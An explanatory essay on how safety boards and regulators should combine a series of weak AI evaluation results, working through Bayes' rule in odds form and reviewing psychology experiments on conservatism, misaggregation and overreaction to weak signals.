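# Misaggregation of weak evidence: how safety bodies and regulators respond to a series of AI evaluation results

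## How separate test results should add up

Misaggregation, a term from psychology, is the error of judging each piece of evidence correctly but changing one's belief too little when combining the pieces. Developers and government institutes test new AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer networks. Misaggregation may matter here because most of these tests are inconclusive on their own. A reviewer, such as a company's safety board or a regulator, receives results over weeks or months and has to decide when together they justify stricter safeguards.

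Suppose five test results come in one after another, each weak evidence that a model has a dangerous ability. At each meeting, the reviewer correctly concludes that the new result alone doesn't justify holding the model back. Yet together the five results can make it more likely than not that the model has the ability, and a reviewer who would hold the model back at those odds should now do so. Judging each result separately won't reveal this, so someone has to keep a running total of the evidence.

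### Bayes' rule in odds form

For example, before any testing, the reviewer starts with a 5% probability (the prior) that the model has a certain dangerous capability. Each test comes back positive 60% of the time if the model has the capability and 30% of the time if it does not.

One positive result should raise the probability that the model has the capability from 5% to about 9.5%, which is called the posterior, the probability after the evidence. Of 1,000 models like this one, 50 have the capability and 950 do not. The test flags 30 of the 50 and 285 of the 950, so only 30 of the 315 flagged models have the capability. Most flagged models are false alarms because far more models lack the capability than have it.

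Odds give a shorter route to the same answer. A probability of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. The likelihood ratio of a result is how many times more probable the result is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false: here 60% over 30%, or 2. Bayes' rule then takes one multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds of 1 to 19 become 2 to 19, which is 2 chances in 21, or 9.5% again. The posterior then becomes the prior for the next test, and the odds double once more.

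| Positive results so far | Odds | Log odds (bits) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 19 | −4.25 | 5.0% |
| 1 | 2 to 19 | −3.25 | 9.5% |
| 2 | 4 to 19 | −2.25 | 17.4% |
| 3 | 8 to 19 | −1.25 | 29.6% |
| 4 | 16 to 19 | −0.25 | 45.7% |
| 5 | 32 to 19 | +0.75 | 62.7% |

The repeated doubling depends on the tests being independent in the sense that, once you know whether the model has the capability, the result of one test doesn't help you predict the result of another.

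The probability column is a poor guide to how much each test contributed. The first positive adds 4.5 percentage points and the fifth adds 17, although the two results are equally strong. The log odds column shows equal contributions, because taking the logarithm of the odds turns multiplication into addition. As Arbital's *Bayes' rule* explains, every result with a ratio of 2 to 1 then adds exactly one bit, whatever the starting odds. (A bit is the unit when the logarithm has base 2, and zero means even odds.) The reviewer starts 4.25 bits below even odds, so reaching even odds takes a little over four positives.

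Alan Turing added up evidence this way in his wartime code-breaking. Good (1979), in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II*, recalls that Turing called the number that multiplies the initial odds to give the final odds the "factor in favour of a hypothesis". Turing worked with its logarithm, which the philosopher Charles Peirce had earlier called the weight of evidence. He measured it in bans, named after the town of Banbury, where a printer produced tens of thousands of sheets for recording these weights. According to lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh, the purpose was to accumulate evidence about the rotor settings of the German Enigma machine. The code-breakers kept the total on paper, although Good, who had been Turing's main statistical assistant, thought that human intuition could directly perceive a change in evidence as small as about a tenth of a ban, or half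 of that. He cites no experiment for this. If he was right, a reviewer could easily perceive the change from one positive result in the running example, which is worth three tenths of a ban.

Negative results belong in the total too. A model with the capability tests negative 40% of the time and a model without it 70% of the time, so a negative has a likelihood ratio of 4/7. One negative on its own lowers the probability from 5% to 2.9%. After five positives, it lowers the probability from 62.7% to 49.0%. A negative cancels about four fifths of a positive. Three positives and two negatives, in any order, raise the probability from 5% to 12.1%.

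The table assumes five positives in a row, which a model that has the capability would produce less than 8% of the time. On average, a test of this quality raises the log odds for a capable model by only 0.28 bits, because some results are negative and lower them. At that rate, it would take about fifteen tests to get from 5% to even odds. In practice, weak evidence should accumulate more slowly and less evenly than the table shows.

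The correct final probability depends on the reviewer's starting probability and on how informative each test is. A colleague who starts from 1% instead of 5% should end at 24.4% after the same five positives. The two reviewers reach different numbers, but both have combined the results correctly, since both multiplied their odds by 32. An error about the tests does more damage, because it compounds with each result. If harmless models in fact test positive 40% of the time, each ratio is 1.5, the five together multiply the odds by 7.6, and the right answer is 28.6%. So a reviewer who stops well short of 62.7% may have combined the results badly, or may have thought each test a little less informative than it was. The second explanation, misperception, has to be ruled out before the error can be called misaggregation.

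### What an AI evaluation reports

An evaluation tests what an AI model can do, or tends to do, in order to judge its risks. It can produce a score on a set of expert questions, a count of harmful answers to hostile prompts, or a comparison between people working with and without the model. To turn any of these results into a likelihood ratio, someone has to estimate how often a dangerous model would produce the result and how often an acceptable one would.

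The second estimate is usually missing. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from a company laboratory, makes this point about red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to draw out harmful behaviour. If an attack works on 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, its success has a ratio of about 1.06, which is next to no evidence that a model is unsafe. To get even the first estimate, testers need a reference model known to have the capability, so they can measure how often their procedure catches it. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such references but almost never report the rate. A real reviewer therefore has to guess at figures like the 60% and 30% in the running example.

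Reassuring results can be just as weak. Kaur considers a benchmark of 520 prompts on which a model produces no harmful output, and asks how well this distinguishes a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 2,000. The likelihood ratio for the higher rate against the lower is 0.77, close to the value of 1 that would mean no evidence either way. For more common harms (1 in 100 against 1 in 200), the same result cuts the odds of the higher rate almost fourteenfold. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on which harm rates are being compared, and for rare catastrophic harms it is weak. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states more generally that tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

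A capability threshold connects such results to a decision. It is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote its first policy of this kind in September 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains the principle as an if-then commitment, under which stricter safeguards apply if a model exceeds a certain capability level. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's framework requires security controls and safeguards at its "High" level, and a halt to development at its "Critical" level until safeguards reach a matching standard.

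For example, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, reported preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Two weeks later, after more evidence and further evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company now believed Astra met the threshold, and that the model required stronger safeguards.

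Results often fall somewhere in between. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where its models pass most of the tests that are quick to run, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but it also lacks strong evidence that the risk is high. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), for example, reports that Anthropic's model Mythos scored above the 75th percentile of human experts on a biology evaluation. Anthropic flagged this as an early indicator, necessary but not sufficient, of the capability its threshold describes. Taken literally, "necessary" means that every model with the capability would get such a score. The strength of the score as evidence of the capability then depends only on what share of models without the capability would also get it. If half of them would, the likelihood ratio is 2, and Mythos's result is one row of the table above.

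A capability threshold specifies what happens if a model has the capability, but usually not how likely this must be before the safeguards apply. Bengio and colleagues note that the developers' frameworks, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, typically contain no explicit quantitative risk thresholds. A reviewer who combined the evidence perfectly and arrived at a 45.7% probability that the model has the capability would still need to know whether that is high enough to trigger the safeguards.

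Deciding whether to act also requires an action threshold, the probability of danger above which acting is expected to do less harm than not acting. Kaur derives it from how bad it would be to release an unsafe model and how bad it would be to delay unnecessarily. If the two are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and the running example crosses it only with the fifth positive result. If an unsafe release is four times as bad, the threshold is 20% and the third positive is enough. If it is a hundred times as bad, the threshold is near 1%, and the reviewer should have acted at the prior of 5%, before any test came back. Failing to add up weak results therefore changes a decision only when the threshold falls between the prior and the correct total. In 2025, several developers acted early by releasing models with extra safeguards because, as Bengio and colleagues report, testing could not rule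 out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A rule of acting when danger cannot be ruled out depends much less on adding up results than a rule of waiting for proof.

### Four reasons for a slow response

The reviewer with an action threshold at even odds has done nothing after five positives. This may be a failure to add the results together. The reviewer may be comparing each new result with the original 5%, reaching 9.5% every time, and finding that tolerable. Laboratory work supports something similar. In *Conservatism in human information processing* (2013 online edition; the work is decades older), the psychologist Edwards reports that people need two to five observations to change their opinions as much as one observation should, and attributes this mainly to misaggregation.

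Or the results may overlap. If the five tests are one set of questions in five wordings, a model that passes one is bound to pass the rest, so the last four results add no information and the probability after five positives is still 9.5%. The correct probability can lie anywhere between that and 62.7%, depending on how much the tests share, and a reviewer who has raised their estimate only a little may have discounted the repetition properly. Reviewers also need care when combining results about different things. A worrying biology score and a worrying hacking score do not add up to a probability of either capability, and a test of last year's model is only indirect evidence about this year's.

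A reviewer can also add up the results correctly and still decide to wait. If their estimate is 45.7% after four positives, a better test is due next week, and no release is planned before then, they lose little by waiting. Policymakers face a harder version of this choice, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, but waiting can leave society exposed.

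Finally, some of the evidence may never have reached the regulator. If the developer holds five positive results and the regulator has seen only two, the regulator's correct figure is 17.4%, and better reasoning will not raise it. This is a realistic possibility for AI. Bengio and colleagues find that policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test their models and monitor emerging risks.

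These reasons can operate together, and they call for different remedies. A running total helps a reviewer who adds results badly, but not one who never received them, and it would mislead a reviewer if it counted overlapping tests in full. That people who act on AI evaluations misaggregate the results is a hypothesis, and no known study has isolated this error among them. A slow response to AI warning signs is not enough to confirm it. One would also need to know what the reviewers believed after each result, how informative they thought each test was, and which results they had.

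## Do people judge single items well and combine them badly?

In a laboratory experiment, unlike in a safety review, the experimenter can choose the evidence, tell people how strong it is and ask for a probability after each piece. Ward Edwards and his colleagues at the University of Michigan began running such experiments in the early 1960s, with money from the United States Air Force, and the hypothesis of misaggregation came out of their work. In *Human Processing of Equivocal Information*, Edwards (1965) remarked that military command systems had become very sophisticated at gathering and displaying information, but that the information was still processed as it had been under Alexander the Great, by showing it to the commander and letting him decide.

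In the group's first experiment, participants had to weigh four hypotheses against 12 possible observations, using a display of 48 probabilities. They consistently changed their estimates too little. Edwards thought at first that a quirk of the set-up might be responsible, so the group simplified the task until it involved only bags of poker chips.

### Bookbags and poker chips

The experimenter tells the participant that one bag holds 70% red chips and 30% blue, and another holds the reverse. The experimenter picks a bag at random, so the prior probability of the mostly red bag is 50%, then draws a chip, shows its colour and puts it back. The participant estimates the probability that the chips are coming from the mostly red bag. They repeat this for further draws, and the experimenter then compares each estimate with the answer from Bayes' rule. In another version, participants see the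 whole sample at once and answer once.

Benjamin (2018), in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*, a review for economists, quotes an illustration from Edwards (1968). Someone draws twelve chips, eight red and four blue, from one of two bags, one mostly red and the other mostly blue. Most people put the probability that the chips came from the mostly red bag at 70% or 80%, but the correct answer is 97%. Each red chip has a likelihood ratio of 7 to 3 in favour of the mostly red bag, and each blue chip cancels one red. That leaves four red chips, so the odds are (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1.

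An answer of 70% means odds of 7 to 3, which a single red chip would justify. An answer of 80% would take a little over one and a half chips. So people who give these answers are responding to four chips' worth of evidence as if it were one or two. That is within Edwards's range, in which people need two to five observations to change their opinion as much as one observation should.

*Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* (Phillips and Edwards, 1966) reports three experiments that varied the priors, the data, the payments and the way people answered. People usually revised their probability estimates too little, which the paper calls "conservatism". The shortfall did not depend on the prior probabilities. It shrank when each piece of evidence was less informative, which is mildly good news for AI evaluations, where most results are weak. It stayed constant as the amount of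 data grew, which counts slightly against misaggregation, since people should make more errors in combining evidence when there is more of it to combine.

### Where the evidence gets lost

Edwards's explanation was that people know how strong the evidence from each chip is but can't combine it across chips. If he was right, people should judge each item's strength well when asked about it separately. Multiplying those judgments together, as Bayes' rule requires, should then give a more accurate result than the participants' own overall estimates.

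Misperception would be an earlier mistake, in judging how likely each sample is. Participants know that a bag is 70% red, but they must judge how often it would yield eight reds in twelve draws, and how often the other bag would. If they think unusual samples are more common than they are, they will treat the sample as weaker evidence than it is. They may then apply Bayes' rule correctly to the wrong inputs. In that case, their stated probabilities should match what Bayes' rule gives from their own estimates, and teaching them the right frequencies should correct the error.

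Or people may reach the right belief but be reluctant to state a number as extreme as 97%. If this response bias is the cause, the error should depend only on how extreme the correct answer is, not on how many items there are. People should then understate the effect of one very informative item as much as the effect of ten weak ones that add up to the same.

Two small experiments from 1968, both described by Benjamin, support misperception. Peterson, Du Charme and Edwards gave 24 undergraduates 57 problems, covering every possible sample of three, five or eight draws at three levels of diagnosticity, and asked how likely it was that each sample came from each bag. They also asked how often each bag would produce each sample. These estimates were nearly right for samples of three but too flat for samples of five and especially eight, with too much probability on rare samples and too little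 on common ones. Putting the flat estimates into Bayes' rule gave almost exactly the probabilities the students had stated, except for the rarest samples, from which students inferred more than their own estimates implied.

Wheeler and Beach found a similar match with 17 participants, who bet on whether samples of eight came from a bag with 60% or 80% of one colour. After each bet, participants learned which bag was correct. By the end, their estimates were no longer too flat and were, if anything, too peaked, but their bets still matched those estimates. We would expect this result from misperception, although the evidence is limited because the two experiments had only 41 participants in total.

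Edwards had helped run the larger of these studies, but he didn't accept it as evidence against misaggregation. *A Response Bias Explanation of Conservative Human Inference* (Du Charme, 1969) reports his objection. The students had estimated the probability of whole samples. Judging how often a bag yields six reds in eight draws requires combining eight draws, so a person who combines badly will get that wrong too. The match might only mean that people combine equally badly in both tasks. Asking about single chips would avoid this problem, but misperception explains little in that case because, as Benjamin points out, it is implausible that someone who knows a bag is 70% red would misjudge the chance of drawing one red chip.

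Evidence for misaggregation came from tasks in which people judged the strength of each item for themselves, as AI reviewers do. In some of these, participants estimated how probable a reconnaissance report would be if war was impending and if it was not, then stated the probability of war after seeing several reports. When the researchers used Bayes' rule to combine the participants' judgements of individual items, the result was closer to the correct answer than the participants' overall judgement. Du Charme lists eight such findings, from simulated military intelligence, medical diagnosis and abstract laboratory tasks. He calls their unanimity impressive but argues for a different explanation.

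Benjamin finds this evidence less convincing, for two reasons. First, participants may have been unsure of their estimates or stated them with error, in which case applying Bayes' rule to those estimates gives the wrong standard. Second, the researchers treated the items as independent, usually without asking participants in enough detail whether they did too. Someone who suspected that two reports came from the same scout would be right to revise their estimate less.

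### Du Charme's students and the tenfold limit

Du Charme, then a doctoral student at Michigan, tested for response bias by using evidence strong enough to justify very large odds. He told 26 students that he had chosen either American men or American women, and showed them the heights of people from the chosen population one at a time. After each height, the students gave their odds by moving a lever along a scale from 1 to 1 up to 1,000,000 to 1.

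Starting from even odds, the students gave nearly correct answers until the correct odds reached about 10 to 1. Beyond that, their answers were increasingly too low. The pattern was the same whether they judged one height or several. A single height that justified odds of about 7,700 to 1 got a median answer of 40 to 1, while students combined several heights well when the heights together justified only modest odds. This is hard to reconcile with misaggregation, because the errors depended on the total strength of the evidence, not on how many pieces it came in. A second experiment, in which 29 students judged the lengths of fictitious species of fish, produced much the same pattern.

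Du Charme also compared how students reacted to the same height at different odds. It moved them less when the odds were already high. The likelihood ratio implied by their answers at lower odds was 1.47 times the ratio at high odds, and he calculated that over six items this gap would grow to a factor of ten.

The results don't fit a simple dislike of big numbers either. When Du Charme announced prior odds of 100 to 1 before showing any heights, students revised their odds nearly correctly up to almost 1,000 to 1. The range in which they were accurate had moved with the starting point. He tentatively concluded that people resist moving too far from whatever odds the experimenter has set. He also allowed that people might be able to absorb only a certain amount of evidence, whatever form it takes. Misaggregation could still explain the results, he wrote, if people combine evidence correctly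 until it passes a limit.

These versions make different predictions for the five-result example, in which a reviewer starts at 5% and should reach 62.7% after five positive tests. If the reviewer ends up too low, a limit at about a tenfold change in the odds can explain it, but a reluctance to state extreme probabilities can't, because 62.7% is not extreme. Three positives multiply the odds by 8 and four by 16, so a reviewer who behaved like Du Charme's students would give accurate estimates through the third result and estimates that are too low from the fourth.

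In 1975, Wheeler and Edwards tested all three explanations in *Misaggregation Explains Conservative Inference About Normally Distributed Populations*, using data of the same statistical type as Du Charme's heights. They concluded in favour of misaggregation. Researchers from the same small circle had therefore reached opposite conclusions using the same type of data.

The best evidence against response bias as a complete explanation comes from a later experiment by the psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky, published in 1992. Their participants judged samples from two equally likely sources, one of which gave a certain signal 60% of the time and the other 40%. Four of the samples had 3 signals out of 3, 4 out of 5, 6 out of 9, and 10 out of 17. In each, the signal outnumbers its opposite by three, so the odds favoring the 60% source are 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4 to 1, which is a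 probability of 77%. If people formed the right belief and then toned it down by a fixed rule, they would give the same answer for all four samples. Benjamin reports that the participants' median answers were less extreme for the larger samples.

Something must therefore go wrong before people choose a number to state, but the experiment doesn't show what. People may find seventeen draws harder to combine than three, which would be misaggregation. But their estimates of sample frequencies also get worse as samples grow, and that could explain the error instead. Or they may respond to the proportion of signals, which falls from 100% to 59% across the four samples.

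The question is still open after fifty years. Benjamin finds evidence for all three explanations and thinks experiments to separate them should be a priority. Sommer and Hemmer (2024) have begun to study one part of the question in *Cognitive Processes and Judgmental Strategies in Belief Updating*, a conference poster with preliminary results. They suggest that people use a fast and roughly correct process when chips appear one at a time, and a slower, more deliberate one when they evaluate a whole sample. They note that Edwards found less conservatism when chips were presented singly, and that nobody has identified the reason.

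If they are right, a reviewer who receives test results one by one has an advantage over one who gets them all in a single dossier, though I wouldn't rely on that.

Edwards reported in 1965 that both kinds of presentation gave about the same shortfall. Benjamin cites two later comparisons, one of which found less extreme answers with single chips, while the other found more extreme ones.

### How large the errors are

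To measure the errors without first settling their cause, Benjamin uses a model that the economist David Grether introduced in 1980. It takes Bayes' rule and puts an exponent on each of its two parts:

stated odds = (likelihood ratio)^c × (prior odds)^d

Someone with c and d both equal to 1 follows Bayes' rule. If c is below 1, the person treats the evidence as weaker than it is, which is called underinference. On the log odds scale, c is the fraction of the correct shift that the evidence produces. If c is 0.5, a result worth one bit moves the person half a bit, so they need two such results to move one bit. Edwards's "two to five observations" therefore corresponds to values of c from 0.5 down to 0.2.

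If d is below 1, the person gives the prior too little weight. This is base-rate neglect, and the best-known example is a problem about a taxi. In a city where 85% of cabs are Blue and 15% are Green, a witness to a hit-and-run accident at night says that the cab was Green. Tests show that the witness identifies colours correctly 80% of the time. The probability that the cab was Green is only 41%, because Green cabs are rare. When the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel gave the problem to high school graduates, the most common answer was 80%, which ignores how rare Green cabs are. Only about a tenth came close to 41%. A reviewer who made the same mistake in the five-result example would jump from 5% to 67% after a single positive test.

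Most people give the prior some weight. In experiments that presented the whole sample at once, Benjamin estimates d, the weight on the prior, at 0.60, and 0.43 when the experimenters paid participants for accuracy.

For single signals, the average c is 0.70 over 16 problems, and 0.86 over the seven problems from experiments that paid participants (with a standard error of 0.078, so a value of 1 is just about possible). So Edwards's claim that people perceive each datum accurately is roughly right, but not exactly. The error would be too small for anyone in the meeting to notice. After one positive in the five-result example, a reviewer with a c of 0.70 and no other error would say 7.9% instead of 9.5%, and one with a c of 0.86 would say 8.7%.

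But such errors compound. A reviewer who read every test with a c of 0.70 and then combined the five readings perfectly would end at 37.3% instead of 62.7%, and one with a c of 0.86 would end at 50.9%. People's judgments of single items would therefore have to be very accurate to rule out misperception.

The meaning of the single-signal result is also disputed. Edwards counted it as evidence for misaggregation, because even one chip has to be combined with the prior. Du Charme replied, in effect, that with prior odds of 1 to 1 this only means multiplying by 1, which is not difficult. Du Charme's argument is stronger. A shortfall on a single piece of evidence must come from something other than misaggregation, or at least not from misaggregation alone.

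Larger samples give much lower figures. Across all the experiments with equal priors that showed the sample at once, c is 0.20, or 0.38 with payment. All nine studies that varied only the sample size and reported enough detail found that underinference got worse as the sample grew. This pattern made misaggregation an attractive explanation, and it conflicts with the constant shortfall that Phillips and Edwards reported.

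Someone reviewing AI evaluations who gets results over several months is more like a participant who answers after each signal. For experiments of this kind, Benjamin draws on eight papers and reports weighted averages of 0.53 for c and 0.88 for d. The drop in c from 0.70 to 0.53 can't be attributed to combining alone, because the two figures come from different studies with different methods. At least one of the sequential studies also asked people about their own performance on an IQ quiz, where they may have cared which answer was true. Isolating the effect of combining would require both measurements from the same people on the same task.

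### The five-result example with laboratory errors

We can still use the averages to see how errors of this size would affect the reviewer in the five-result example. At each step, the reviewer takes their last answer as the prior, raises its odds to the power 0.88, and multiplies the result by 1.44 (2 to the power 0.53) instead of 2.

| Positive results so far | Correct probability | Biased reviewer's probability | Biased reviewer's last step (bits; correct step is 1) |
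|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% | – |
| 1 | 9.5% | 9.8% | 1.04 |
| 2 | 17.4% | 16.9% | 0.91 |
| 3 | 29.6% | 26.3% | 0.81 |
| 4 | 45.7% | 36.8% | 0.71 |
| 5 | 62.7% | 47.3% | 0.62 |

The reviewer's first answer is about right, though slightly too high. By the fifth result, the reviewer's answer is more than 15 percentage points too low. Someone who checked the reviewer's reasoning after only one or two tests would not have found a problem.

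The reviewer is accurate early on only because two errors happen to cancel. Underinference makes each positive result add only 0.53 bits. The reviewer also forgets 12% of their current log odds at every step because of base-rate neglect, which moves them towards even odds. They start 4.25 bits below even odds, so the first step of forgetting moves them up by 0.51 bits, for a total of 1.04 bits. This is almost exactly what one positive test should contribute. As the reviewer gets closer to even odds, there is less to forget, and by the fifth test base-rate neglect adds only 0.09 bits.

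At the end, the original prior holds the reviewer back by only 2.24 bits, when it should do so by 4.25. The five positives count for 2.09 bits instead of 5. The reviewer has underweighted both, but the evidence more than the prior.

If the prior were 50%, base-rate neglect would not offset the underinference at first. Five positives should raise a reviewer's estimate to 97%, but this reviewer would reach only 81%. Once the estimate is above 50%, base-rate neglect pulls it down, adding to the underinference instead of offsetting it. No number of positives would take this reviewer past about 95.5%.

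With an action threshold of 20%, the biased reviewer still acts on time, after the third positive. With a threshold of 50%, they don't act until the sixth, when their estimate reaches 56.8%. At that higher threshold, errors of average laboratory size would delay this reviewer by one test. That could matter a great deal if the next test is months away or the model ships in the meantime, but it is much less serious than never reacting.

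The path in the table is only an illustration, not a forecast of what a safety board will do. The eight papers give values of c from 0.25 to 1.23. With d held at 0.88, the lowest value would put the reviewer at 29.5% after five positives, and the highest would put them at 85.8%, well above the correct answer. Underinference also tends to be milder when signals are weak, and people sometimes overreact to very weak ones, so an average over stronger signals may exaggerate the problem for AI evaluations.

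Participants also varied widely around these averages. In several of the sequential experiments, between a third and a half of them did not change their answer after receiving a signal. An average c of 0.53 may therefore describe hardly anyone. On a real board, some members might follow the evidence fairly well while others keep their original view, and the outcome would depend on who has the deciding vote.

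Training might help, but the evidence is thin. A 1969 study compared ordinary participants with undergraduates who had received 114 hours of lectures, exercises and other practice with probabilities, and the trained group came much closer to Bayes' rule. Donnell and Du Charme told participants the correct probability after each of 60 problems, and the shortfall disappeared, mostly within the first ten. But the participants then overshot on a new kind of problem that untrained people tend to get right, because they had learned to give more extreme answers without getting better at drawing inferences.

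## What people do with a run of weak signals

Benjamin's averages, in which people update their beliefs only about half as much as each new signal warrants, come from experiments with fairly informative signals. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) points out that none of the more than 500 experimental treatments with simple two-way signals in his survey used a signal with a likelihood ratio below 1.5. Many AI evaluation results are weaker than that. In the paper's own experiments with weaker signals, people updated their beliefs more than the signals warranted.

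### Overreaction to very weak evidence

In March 2021 they recruited participants online and analysed the answers of the 500 who passed an attention check. A computer had picked one of two decks of cards, Green or Purple, with equal probability. Participants knew how many diamonds and spades each deck held, saw the suit of one card, and gave the probability that it came from the Green deck. The strength of this evidence varied across 16 levels. The weakest should have moved people from 50% to 50.5%, and the strongest to 95.3%. Five randomly chosen participants received a bonus of $10 or $100, and accurate answers raised their chance of getting $100.

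People reacted to the weakest cards as if the cards were about twice as informative as they were. This overreaction faded out at likelihood ratios between 1.5 and 2. At ratios above 2, people reacted too little, as in the older experiments. The best-fitting curve switches from overreaction to underreaction at a ratio of about 1.8. A dislike of answering "50%" doesn't explain the overreaction, because 69 of the 72 people who saw a completely uninformative card answered exactly 50%.

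The explanation that Augenblick and colleagues propose is a kind of misperception. People sense the strength of a signal only roughly, and in relative terms, much as they judge the weight of an object or the brightness of a light. To make up for the roughness, they blend their impression with an expectation of how strong signals usually are. The blending pulls weak signals up towards the middle of the range and strong signals down towards it. On average, this gives

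perceived strength = k × (true strength)^β

where strength is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The exponent β is the weight that people put on their impression, as opposed to their expectation, so it falls as the impression gets noisier. The answers give a β of 0.76 and a k of 0.88. If noise is the cause, people with noisier impressions should make both errors to a greater degree, and they did. Participants who scored lowest on a short test of reflective reasoning put more weight on weak cards and less on strong ones than the best scorers.

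Each positive in the five-result example has a ratio of 2, which is close to the crossing point. With these values of β and k, the reviewer would read each positive as a ratio of 1.95. If they then combined the five readings correctly, they would reach 59.7% instead of 62.7%, a very small error.

A reviewer who follows the formula overrates weaker results. Kaur's red-team attack, for example, has a ratio of 1.06, which the formula raises to 1.11. About twelve such successes equal one positive in the five-result example, but this reviewer would think seven were enough.

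This is a problem for the view that misaggregation explains slow responses to weak evidence. If people overreact to each weak item, they will underestimate the total only if they lose more weight when combining the items than the overreaction added. There is some evidence of such a loss in the experiment, where participants gave three cards shown at once less weight than a single card that should have led to the same answer. But the three-card questions always came later in the session, and participants may have become more cautious by then, since their overreaction to weak cards was already shrinking with each round of practice.

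Participants also misjudged how much evidence to buy. When Augenblick and colleagues offered up to three cards for sale before the draw, most people bought at least one card from decks so similar that no card was worth its price. When the cards were most informative, 81% bought fewer than three, even though buying all three would have paid off. A safety team with the same tendency would commission too many weak tests and too few strong ones.

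People solving probability puzzles might do better with experience and real stakes, so the same paper also examines sports betting and options on the S&P 500 share index. Nobody knows the true strength of a day's news about a share index, but it is still possible to check whether beliefs move too much. On average, a Bayesian's beliefs should move only as much as they reduce uncertainty, where movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probability p, and uncertainty is p(1 − p). A belief that swings from 50% to 70% and back has moved without reducing uncertainty, which a Bayesian's beliefs will sometimes do, but not on average. In both markets, prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and each piece of news was only slightly informative. In the last two weeks before an option expired, its price moved by the right amount or too little. Option prices also reflect how traders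 feel about risk, so they are an imperfect record of beliefs, but the pattern is the same as in the laboratory.

### A belief people reach themselves

In the main experiment, participants started again from even odds with each card. A reviewer of AI evaluations carries a belief from one result to the next, so the reviewer's task is closer to the one in *The Structure of Sequential Updating* (Sarnoff, 2025), a working paper. Participants in that study saw four signals in turn and gave a probability after each. Each signal had a ratio of 1.5 in some groups and 4 in others. On average, the participants' answers were close to correct.

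The same people also answered one-off questions, in which Sarnoff gave them a prior and they updated it on a single signal. Under Bayes' rule, a person who has reached, say, 70% by following the signals should respond to the next signal exactly as they would if given 70% as a prior. Instead, people's answers in the sequence were more extreme than their one-off answers by up to 15 percentage points, about as much as one additional signal would add.

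People seem to judge the sequence as a whole instead of updating their last answer. Two signals in favour and one against justify the same belief as one signal in favour. Yet participants gave answers 4 to 10 points higher when they had seen more signals, even after controlling for their immediately preceding belief.

A quarter to a third of them also overreacted to the last signal when it contradicted the others. They gave answers 25 to 57 points lower than when the odd signal came earlier, and often favoured the wrong hypothesis. A reviewer who did this with four worrying results and one reassuring one would reach a very different conclusion if the reassuring result came last than if it came earlier.

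These findings undermine the usual way of modelling a series, in which a person applies fixed values of c and d to their last answer at every step. Sarnoff found that such models fit poorly after the first signal, so the biased reviewer who reached 47.3% in the five-result example is at best a rough approximation. The findings also suggest that two members of a safety board could react differently to the same news. Suppose one has followed four positive tests and reached 45.7%, while the other has just joined and read "45.7%" in a memo. When the fifth positive arrives, the first member is likely to change their estimate more. However, Sarnoff's participants started from even or moderately uneven odds, and people starting from 5% might not behave the same way.

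### Averaging in place of multiplying

Hardly anyone multiplies odds in their head. Suppose that 1% of newborns have a genetic trait. Of those who test positive on test A, 70% have the trait, and of those who test positive on test B, 20% do. The tests are independent once you know whether a child has the trait. What is the probability that a child who tests positive on both has the trait?

The prior odds are 1 to 99. A positive on test A alone raises them to 7 to 3, a likelihood ratio of 231. A positive on test B alone raises them to 1 to 4, a ratio of about 25. Positives on both tests multiply the prior odds by about 5,700, which gives nearly 58 to 1, or a probability of 98.3%. Piccione and Rubinstein (2024) report in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals* that many of their colleagues who know probability theory found this surprising.

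The two signals that Piccione and Rubinstein describe as weak are, by their likelihood ratios, far stronger than anything in the five-result example. They look weak because readers see the probability after each test and have to work out for themselves how far it has moved. A probability of 20% is twenty times the base rate here, even though it sounds fairly reassuring.

Students at New York University and the University of East Anglia answered a version of the problem that described the trait as affecting "a very small proportion" of newborns. Any answer of at least 91% counted as correct, and only 3% of the 93 respondents gave one. A fifth averaged the two figures and said 45%. Another 14% took the higher figure, 70%, and 14% multiplied the two and said 14%. Four in five gave an answer no higher than 70%, so for them the second positive test added nothing or even counted against the trait.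 The students received no reward for accuracy and typically took about two minutes, but their mistakes were not random. When 92 other students answered for two different pairs of tests, nobody was right, and about 60% used the same simple formula both times.

Each positive in the five-result example, taken alone, implies a probability of 9.5%. The students' rules would combine the positives as follows.

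| Rule | After 1 positive | After 3 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 9.5% | 29.6% | 62.7% |
| Average of the separate figures | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Highest of the separate figures | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| One minus the product of the chances of being harmless | 9.5% | 25.9% | 39.4% |
| Product of the separate figures | 9.5% | 0.09% | 0.0008% |

A reviewer who averages the reports' estimates will never act unless their threshold is below 9.5%. They read five estimates of 9.5% as five experts agreeing, and would read fifty as even firmer agreement. Averaging fails here because each estimate starts again from the original 5% and adds only that report's new evidence. It would be sensible if all five estimates were based on the same evidence.

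Of the students' rules, only the one that multiplies the chances of being harmless makes the estimate rise with every positive. Its error is also the hardest to notice. After two positives the estimate is slightly too high, at 18.1% instead of 17.4%, and it crosses an action threshold of 20% at the same positive as the correct estimate. With a threshold of 50%, the reviewer would wait for the seventh positive instead of the fifth.

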